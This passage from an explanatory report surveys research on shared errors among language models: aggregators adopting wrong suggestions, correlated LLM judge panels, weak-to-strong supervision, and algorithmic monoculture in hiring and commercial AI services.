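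An aggregator is a language model with its own systematic errors, and a proposal may confirm one of them. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models respond to suggested answers. They had each model solve arithmetic problems many times without help and recorded its most common wrong answer to each. Then they gave the model the same problem with a suggested answer attributed to a user or a tool such as a calculator. The suggestion was either the model's usual wrong answer or a different wrong number about equally far from the correct one.

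All nine models in this experiment accepted a suggested wrong number more readily when it was their own usual mistake. Gemma-4-31B accepted its usual mistake 65.4% of the time and other wrong numbers 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own mistake 99% of the time and other mistakes about 65% of the time. The models often favoured their usual mistake over the truth even without a suggestion, so they might have made many of these errors anyway. But a proposer added to correct the aggregator doesn't help if it repeats the aggregator's mistake.

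This may explain why Qwen gained more from six Llama proposals than from six of its own, although Li and colleagues did not test that. It also suggests choosing an aggregator whose errors differ from the proposers'.

Wrong proposals can harm a good aggregator more than a poor one. A nearly correct suggestion raised a model's accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it almost never solved alone, but on problems it usually solved, the same kind of suggestion cut accuracy from 76% to 22% in one case. A proposer that helps the current aggregator could therefore hurt a stronger replacement.

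Asking the aggregator to be critical, as the original MoA prompt does, may not stop it from adopting wrong answers. In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it had to judge them, but adopted every one when it had to solve the puzzles and received the same solutions as suggestions. The other 11 models also adopted at least 93% of the suggestions they had rejected as judges.

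These experiments used open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most involved a single suggestion and a short reply. An aggregator that compares several full explanations could therefore do better. On some science problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted 45% of wrong suggestions when it reasoned briefly and 21% when it reasoned longest. Most of the other models used little of the space they had for reasoning.

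An aggregator can also choose the wrong answer when a shared error is more common than the correct answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes judging the reasoning without favouring an answer just because it appears often.

*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps one explanation for each distinct answer and rewrites them all in the same style, so that neither popularity nor polished writing can sway the choice. If the aggregating models still disagree, the procedure presents each one's chosen answer as a minority view and asks again. Under this pressure, models change wrong choices more often than right ones. The procedure also improved the accuracy of MoA and of debates between models.

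### When mixing helps

When answers can't be checked reliably, a mixed ensemble needs models that are about equally good and fail on different questions. Whether models meet these conditions depends on the task, but a few hundred graded questions from that task are enough for a rough test. If one model is much better than the others, using it alone or asking it several times is usually better than mixing.

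When answers can be checked reliably, it matters much less whether the models are equally good. The best model solved 82.5% of Chen's programming problems, while 92.1% were solved by at least one of the 18 models. Someone who ran all 18 programs through a thorough set of tests and kept one that passed would reach the higher figure. Weak models would add expense without lowering accuracy, because their faulty programs would fail the tests instead of outvoting a correct one.

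On the remaining five problems, every program would fail the tests. There would be no correct program to return, but the tests would show that every model had failed, whereas a vote could still have picked a wrong program. This only works if the tests catch the mistakes the models share.

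## Panels of AI judges and checkers

Tests can expose a faulty program, but no test can confirm that a summary is faithful or that an essay answers the question. Developers often use an LLM judge for those checks, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading.

### How a shared mistake gets past a judge

Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and approves any answer that matches. It will wrongly approve an answer when both models make the same mistake, and wrongly reject one when only the judged model is right. The error in the judged model's score is therefore

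(share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (share on which only the judged model is right)

In this invented example, the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weak model | Weak model from the judge's family | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | 560 | 760 |
| Only the judge right | 250 | 240 | 40 |
| Only the judged model right | 50 | 40 | 140 |
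| Both wrong, same answer | 90 | 140 | 40 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Score from the judge | 64% | 70% | 80% |

The strong model is 30 points more accurate than either weak model, but the judge scores it only 16 points above the unrelated weak model and 10 points above the one related to the judge.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judge by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. On HELM, each company's most accurate model served as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Much of this follows from the arithmetic above, because these judges never read the other models' reasoning. A judge that does read it might recognise a good argument for an answer it would not have given.

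Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer each of 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once with the answer options and once in their own words. They chose questions that make sense without the options. Nine judge models then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity (CAPA) to each judge.

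All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate when given multiple-choice options (51%, compared with 41%). Accurate models tend to resemble a good judge and also deserve high scores, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges, which means similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The control is imperfect because some models may be better at writing free answers than their multiple-choice results suggest.

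Using three judges, including GPT-5, Kuai and colleagues found a link between shared failures (BEI or CIG) and mistaken approvals. The rank correlation was about 0.5, even though they measured shared failures on different subjects from the ones they used to test the judges. But part of the correlation may come from accuracy rather than shared mistakes, because weak models tend to have a higher BEI and approvals of their answers are less reliable anyway. For example, if a judge approves every right answer and one wrong answer in five, its approvals are correct 98% of the time for a model with 90% accuracy and 83% of the time for one with 50%.

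### Preference for the same family

A judge might also favour a related model's answers because of how they are written. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each judge compared answers from every pair of these families on 194 requests, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements in total. No model judged its own answers.

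Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Counting a tie as half a win, Yi's answers won 50% of their comparisons when Yi was the judge and 42% when the other three models judged. By this measure every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing how often each judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers the others would instead show a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. That comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, so even an unbiased judge would prefer Qwen's.

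Adjusting for human ratings of quality did not reduce the preference. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests, but does not prove, that familiarity contributes to the preference. Answer order was an even bigger problem, as the judge picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

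### Nine judges, 2.18 effective votes

A panel of different judges should cancel out preferences and mistakes unique to one of them. Kohli measured how independent the judgements in such a panel are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

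The main test used 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, divided equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, but would have been right on about 94% with independent judges.

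The 94% figure accounts for difficulty only roughly. In the calculation, each judge's accuracy can differ between the three levels of human disagreement, but all pairs at the same level count as equally hard. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. A finer measure might explain more of why the judges err together, but it would not make the panel more accurate.

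Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers:

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

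The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to it on the other three tests. But it beat the average judge on MNLI by 4.5 points, which matters when there are no labelled examples to show which judge is best.

Adding judges helped little. On MNLI, five judges already had 1.96 effective votes on average, and no panel with the same correlation could exceed 2.6. Removing one judge made the panel more accurate in six of nine cases. Each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

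The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. Two independent judges of average accuracy would be wrong about 10% of the time when they agreed, if their errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels. So in this test, agreement among all nine judges was about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone, while accuracy weighting uses the true labels to give better judges more influence. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges on any test. Giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

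Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the comparison favours people because the most common human label counts as the truth, so the human figure can't reflect mistakes that most people share. If 80 out of 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label and the 20 who read it correctly count as wrong.

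### Are the human labels a fair standard?

"A woman is outdoors with her pet" seems to follow from "A woman is walking a dog in the park", unless the dog belongs to someone else. If 49 people answer that it follows and 45 answer that it neither follows nor contradicts, "follows" becomes the correct answer in the key. Nine judges who all answer "neither" because the dog's owner is unknown would then all be marked wrong, although 45 people gave the same answer.

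Many of the panel's worst failures were on pairs that people also disagreed about. On 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, the most common human label had less than half of the votes. Thirty-six of the 51 came from the third of pairs with the most human disagreement, and five came from the third with the least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. The 72.0% and the 5.1% therefore partly measure how models' reading of ambiguous sentences differs from the most common human reading, and differing from that reading isn't always a mistake.

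Ambiguity does not explain the low number of effective votes. The panel still had only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. The RewardBench figure is less reliable because the panel was wrong on only about 73 of 1,000 items, so a few dozen faulty labels could produce much of the correlation. But faulty or ambiguous labels could explain all the results only if they affected every one of these tests.

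*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found few effective votes in another panel, which had ten open-weight judges: 3.51 on RewardBench and 2.89 on the safety test PKU-SafeRLHF. It warns that when ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, researchers who treat the 1,000 votes as independent observations will be too confident in their results.

### Twenty-one judges that beat their best member

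Amazon researchers got a better result from a panel with almost as few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different companies with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges. They read product descriptions and decided whether a stated detail, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the panel was right on 95.2% of the 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

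This is compatible with Kohli's result, because a panel's gain also depends on how accurate its judges are. The average judge erred on 12% of products in Amazon's test and 32% of pairs in Kohli's MNLI test.

In a simple model of correlated errors, the share of judges who err varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, fitted to the observed error rate and correlation. For a two-option test with Amazon's figures, the majority of a large panel would err on about 7% of items, roughly 40% fewer than an average judge. With Kohli's figures, it would err on 28%, only 13% fewer than an average judge. Amazon's real panel erred on 4.8% of items and Kohli's on 28.0%.

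The labels also favoured Amazon's panel. Each product came with a label from the software that generated it. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without further review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert decided the other cases. The panel was therefore correct by definition on most products, and any single judge that disagreed with it on those products was counted as wrong.

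An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. If the same share of all accepted labels is wrong, the panel's accuracy falls from 95.2% to about 93%. The best single judge would match the panel only if it had been right in about three-quarters of the cases where the panel and the software agreed on a wrong label. The panel's lead is therefore probably real but smaller than three points.

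Using different models helped more than rewording the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of products, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Each model came from a different company, so the experiment can't show whether three models from one company would have done just as well.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Amazon's expert checked 400 labels, 100 of which came from unanimous votes. The expert rejected 12 labels, none of them from a unanimous vote. In Kohli's test, unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time. So how far agreement can be trusted depends on the task, and some results are much worse than 9%.

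Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the study's 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from the science test GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME. More agreement went with more correct answers, but the correlation ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

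GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers of the models, but its consistent answers were among the least reliable. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. These models are from 2025 and do not reason at length before answering, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

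Some of the confident errors also appeared in another company's models. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six, which could be chance. All four models missed the same six questions, including one where they all chose D and the correct answer is listed as B. Ding warns that some GPQA questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few of these shared errors may not be errors.

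Agreement was more useful for saving money. Stopping once a model's answers had clearly converged, instead of always collecting 50, cut the number of answers by 60% without making the majority answer less accurate.

### Weighting judges and choosing checkers

If judges share mistakes, one remedy is to give less weight to those whose errors overlap. Kuai and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. Each judge's weight rises with its accuracy and falls with its BEI and CIG, measured both against the other judges and against the model under evaluation. The researchers set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500:

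| Method | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 84.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 88.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy and shared errors | 88.2% |

The full method gained 3.5 points over equal votes, but weighting votes by accuracy alone accounts for 3.4 of those points. Accuracy weighting barely improved Kohli's panel, probably because those judges were about equally good. In this panel, an equal vote lets two weaker models overrule GPT-5. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 judging alone, so the weighted panel may be no better than its best member.

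Another remedy is to choose a checker that makes different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested this on 300 claims with prepared evidence. A single judge gave a verdict on each claim. Separately, other copies of the same model proposed quotations for and against the claim, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. An auditor then decided what each quotation showed, without knowing which side had proposed it. If the auditor's reading supported a verdict, that verdict replaced the judge's; otherwise the judge's verdict stood.

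| Judge and proposers | Auditor | Error consistency between the new verdicts and the judge's | Claims right, judge alone | Claims right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 156 | 176 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 156 | 177 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 156 | 186 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 186 | 195 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 186 | 197 |

When Qwen 27B was the judge, the most helpful auditor was the smaller Qwen 9B. An auditor from Google's Gemma family helped no more than a second copy of Qwen 27B. When each model judged alone, Qwen 27B's errors overlapped more with Gemma's (error consistency of 0.78) than with Qwen 9B's (0.52). In this case, choosing the auditor from a different company would have meant using the less helpful one.

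The arrangement with the lowest error consistency gained the most (10 points), and the one with the highest gained the least (3 points). The study describes this as an observation, not a law, because it tested only six arrangements. The pattern is weak between those two extremes, because Gemma helped slightly more than the 27B auditor even though its verdicts overlapped more with the judge's.

The two Qwen models erred differently largely because Qwen 27B answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93 for Qwen 9B. That answer was correct for 45 claims. As the auditor, Qwen 9B therefore helped mainly by giving verdicts where Qwen 27B, the judge, had not. But the pair got 186 claims right, no more than Qwen 9B got right alone with much less compute. Every arrangement also replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones.

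### Learning from a model that errs differently

An AI checker can also supply training labels. In weak-to-strong training, a developer trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers study this as a small-scale version of a future problem in which people or weaker AI systems have to supervise more capable ones. The stronger model, or student, can become more accurate than its supervisor.

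Goel and colleagues trained three student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisor models with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. The supervisors, already trained on the tasks, had an average accuracy of 79.2%. Training on their labels raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%.

Students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of it reflects how much more accurate the supervisor was. A student that starts well behind its supervisor has more to learn and also gives different answers. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% of the total variation before that control.

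The usual explanation for weak-to-strong training is that the supervisor's labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues argue that the student also gains knowledge that only the supervisor has. To test this, they trained a second copy of each student on the true labels to measure what the student could learn without the supervisor. Of the questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% correctly.

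Their conclusion that this 42% can only come from the supervisor's knowledge is too strong. Two training runs on the same labels would also differ on some questions, so some of these answers may be right by chance. Training a third copy on the true labels from a different random starting point would show how many.

To find out whether differing errors cause the larger gains, researchers would need to make a supervisor less like its student without making it less accurate. Goel and colleagues call this an open problem.

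## When many institutions rely on the same models: theory and evidence on monoculture

A company can replace one of its AI judges if it finds them making the same mistakes, but employers who buy screening software from the same vendor can't easily detect and correct the mistakes they share, because each knows only its own decisions. Theory predicts that relying on the same software could hurt both the employers, who may hire worse people, and the applicants whom every employer rejects.

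### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms' own rankings have independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

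Suppose there are three candidates, two equally good and one weak. In this invented example, the two methods place the weak candidate as follows:

| Method | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own ranking | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Algorithm | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The algorithm is better because it makes the worst mistake half as often. If both firms use it, one hires the first person on the list and the other hires the second, so one of them gets the weak candidate 10% + 40% = 50% of the time.

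If both firms use their own rankings, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm chooses between the weak candidate and the remaining good one, and its own ranking has them in the wrong order 35% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the weak candidate 20% + 80% × 35% = 48% of the time, which is slightly less often than with the better tool.

Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. This is a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate, averaged over going first and going second:

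| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 24% | 25.75% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up at 25%, although they would have been at 24% if neither had. The pair does best when only one firm uses the algorithm, which lowers the chance of a weak hire to about 43%, but then the other firm would gain by adopting it too.

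The shared list does harm because the firm that hires second has to take the second name on it, whereas its own ranking would bring new information to the choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has hired its first choice and must fill another post. Under their assumptions, the committee should make a new ranking the next day instead of taking the next name on the old one.

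They prove that, under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either list's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Not every more accurate algorithm causes this loss. In the example, an algorithm that put the weak candidate first 2% of the time and second 8% of the time would lead to a weak hire in only 10% of cases, even if both firms used it.

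In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the loss. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They allow any number of firms and any number of sources of advice, some shared and some private. They prove that the best possible choice of sources leads to hires worth at most twice as much as the hires firms make when each chooses sources in its own interest. In the example, the best choices yield 1.57 good hires on average and self-interested choices yield 1.50, a ratio of 1.05.

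The proof compares the selfish outcome with the best one in two cases. If at least half of the best outcome's value comes from candidates whom other firms would already have hired in the selfish outcome, the selfish outcome has at least that half. Otherwise, the amounts each firm could get by switching alone to the source it uses in the best outcome add up to at least half of the best outcome's value. No firm can do better by switching alone from the selfish outcome, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

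Kleinberg and colleagues call this "a rather reassuring answer", though monoculture can still destroy up to half of the value. The result also requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The loss can be unlimited if there is no limit on how far sources can violate this condition. The result counts only the value of the people hired, so it doesn't address what happens to those rejected.

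### Counting the people whom every system fails

Bommasani and colleagues wrote *Picking on the Same Person* about those people. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that if decision-makers use systems with shared parts, such as training data or a base model, more people will fail everywhere. To test it, they divide the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate that independence would produce:

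homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three employers reject 20%, 25% and 40% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2% of the people who apply to all of them. If all three reject 10% instead, homogenization is 10% / 2% = 5. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The numerator is the all-wrong rate β, applied to people instead of questions.

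Bommasani and colleagues trained models on three datasets that researchers use to study algorithmic fairness. Sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In tests with CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text, outcomes were consistently more homogeneous when they left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two companies that build on the same foundation model may therefore fail the same people more often if they leave it unchanged than if each fine-tunes it.

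### Commercial systems that fail together

Those experiments used models that the researchers had built themselves. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The data cover three tasks, with three services for each, on eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. In these five, the last two columns follow from the published error rates:

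| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Positive or negative text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 2.1% | 0.23% | 9 |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 22 |
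| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

On all eleven datasets, the three services fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is hard to interpret alone. In the table, it is about 65 times higher for spoken commands than for faces, yet all three services fail on 15 times as many faces as commands. When error rates are low, independent errors would almost never coincide, so even a few joint failures produce a very large ratio.

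Some of the overlap comes from difficult examples. Toups and colleagues found that the services failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also did so on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the examples would have to be roughly three and a half times as error-prone as average.

The data also track the same services over time, unlike the surveys of language models. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 correct answers. Amazon corrected 78 errors that Baidu and Google were also making, but it made 78 new errors on other examples that both got wrong. The number of examples that all three got wrong did not change.

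This was an extreme case of a general pattern. When a service improved, an average of 27% of its earlier errors were on examples that the other two also got wrong, but only 10% of its improvement came on such examples. Suppose a service makes 100 errors, shares 27 of them with the others, and corrects 20, including two shared ones. The shared portion of its errors then rises from 27% to 31% (25 of the remaining 80). The convergence hypothesis predicts this kind of change. However, these services are older classifiers, not current language models, and the result might only mean that the shared errors were on harder examples.

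Human experts can share mistakes as much as models do. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. But on images of the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' rate of shared failure, measured the same way, did not differ significantly by skin colour. Two models and two doctors are too few to draw strong conclusions about AI and doctors in general, but the results show that replacing people with models can change which patients get a wrong diagnosis that no one corrects.

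### Four million job applications

The Toups study ran real products on standard test data, while *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used decisions about real job applicants. The vendor pymetrics provided records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. On average, the model does not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers usually reject these without further review.

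Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had turned down the average 41.8% of its applicants and the decisions had been independent, these figures would have been about 3% and 1 in 6,000.

One reason is that pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for each new application. One set of poor results can therefore affect many applications, even when the companies use different models. Some companies did share a model, and 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. But few people applied to two companies with the same model, so these cases explain little of the total.

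The comparison with independence doesn't account for the applicants' own qualities. Ten careful recruiters working separately would all reject someone unsuited to office work, and the calculation would count this as homogenization. The researchers therefore looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independence predicts, and they conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised screening.

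That conclusion goes too far. The earlier experiment tested for discrimination, so it used résumés that were about equally appealing apart from details such as names. Employers had few differences in quality to agree on, and their decisions might have been much more correlated if the applicants had varied as much as real ones do. The experiment shows that employers can decide independently about similar applicants, but it isn't a fair baseline for a pool that includes both strong and weak ones.

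Researchers also can't always settle this by estimating applicants' quality from the decisions. Jo and colleagues showed with OpenAI's models that when an analysis includes only similar systems, their shared weaknesses can look like difficult cases. Likewise, if every employer used similar software, the people it wrongly rejected would look like weak applicants.

A simulation with the pymetrics models is more informative. Pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but no one can apply for every job. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions related to the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. With independent decisions, ten would have been enough. Getting a job would take more applications, because a recommendation only gets an application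 in front of a person.

Few people in the data were rejected repeatedly by pymetrics models, because most applied to only one pymetrics position. But pymetrics is one of several vendors, and the data can't show how the same people fared with employers that used other software or none.

Combining data from many employers can also hide discrimination. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

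### A simulated job market with language models

The pymetrics models were simple classifiers from one company. Kim and colleagues simulated employers screening applicants with language models from different companies. They used the 20 models and 60 résumés from their survey. Each simulated firm picked a model at random, had it rank the applicants for the same job description, and interviewed the top quarter.

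With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. If they had all used the same model, it would have been 75%, since every firm would have interviewed the same people. By this measure, the 20 firms gave applicants about as many chances as five or six independent firms, which would also have left out about 20% of applicants.

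Firms excluded somewhat more people when they used only the latest models, or only models from a single company, than when they chose at random from all 20. These differences were small compared with the effect of giving every firm the same model.

The simulation assumes that all the firms have the same job description and that each interviews a fixed quarter of applicants, with no human involvement. It also doesn't account for whether applicants are qualified. Some of the 20% may have been unqualified for the job, so the figure is not a rate of unfair exclusion. Real employers differ more in what they want, which would lower the figure.

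### Is exclusion the right objection?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the best-known moral case against monoculture in 2022. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes and disputes it. Creel and Hellman object to a system that shuts the same people out everywhere, even when those people don't belong to any particular social group. In later work, Creel argues that such people could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them. She proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

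Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They take this point from a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in which many firms compete for candidates and candidates can choose between offers. A candidate rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by all, because once the best candidate has a job, the first firm's runner-up becomes the second firm's first choice.

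Peng and Garg also found that monoculture can benefit applicants. Suppose two firms each have one job to fill from many applicants. If the firms rank applicants independently, they will probably choose different people. Each of those people gets one offer, which has a 50% chance of coming from the firm they prefer. If the firms share a ranking, both choose the same person, who takes the job at the firm they prefer. The other job goes to the second-ranked person, who has a 50% chance of preferring that firm. On average, 75% of the people hired under a shared ranking work at the firm they prefer.

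Kim and colleagues saw this in another simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. Applicants who got jobs liked their firms most when all the firms used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who have the time to apply widely. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to get a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

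The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. They hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though these models made more similar decisions than a random selection of models. In this simulation, the latest models' extra accuracy mattered more than their greater similarity.

The fixed-jobs reply works only for things in fixed supply. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, and a speech recogniser can work for any number of users. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of people who would repay a loan. If the banks all make the same mistakes, 10% of these people can't get a loan anywhere, compared with 0.1% if the mistakes are independent. Hedden and Raghavan agree that independent algorithms would accept more people if every firm took anyone above a fixed score, but they consider such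 a rule unrealistic for jobs. The exclusion argument is therefore much stronger for loans, diagnoses and access to software than for hiring, where most of the debate has taken place.

They also doubt that monoculture always makes exclusion last longer. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms completely reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again. If they had shared a ranking, the reversal would have given the bottom candidate a job.

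A related objection is that monoculture prevents people from improving their chances. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this depends on what the algorithm measures. If it rewards education or experience, people can still improve their chances everywhere at once. A single algorithm may be easier to game, but applicants facing many algorithms could also concentrate on gaming one firm's system.

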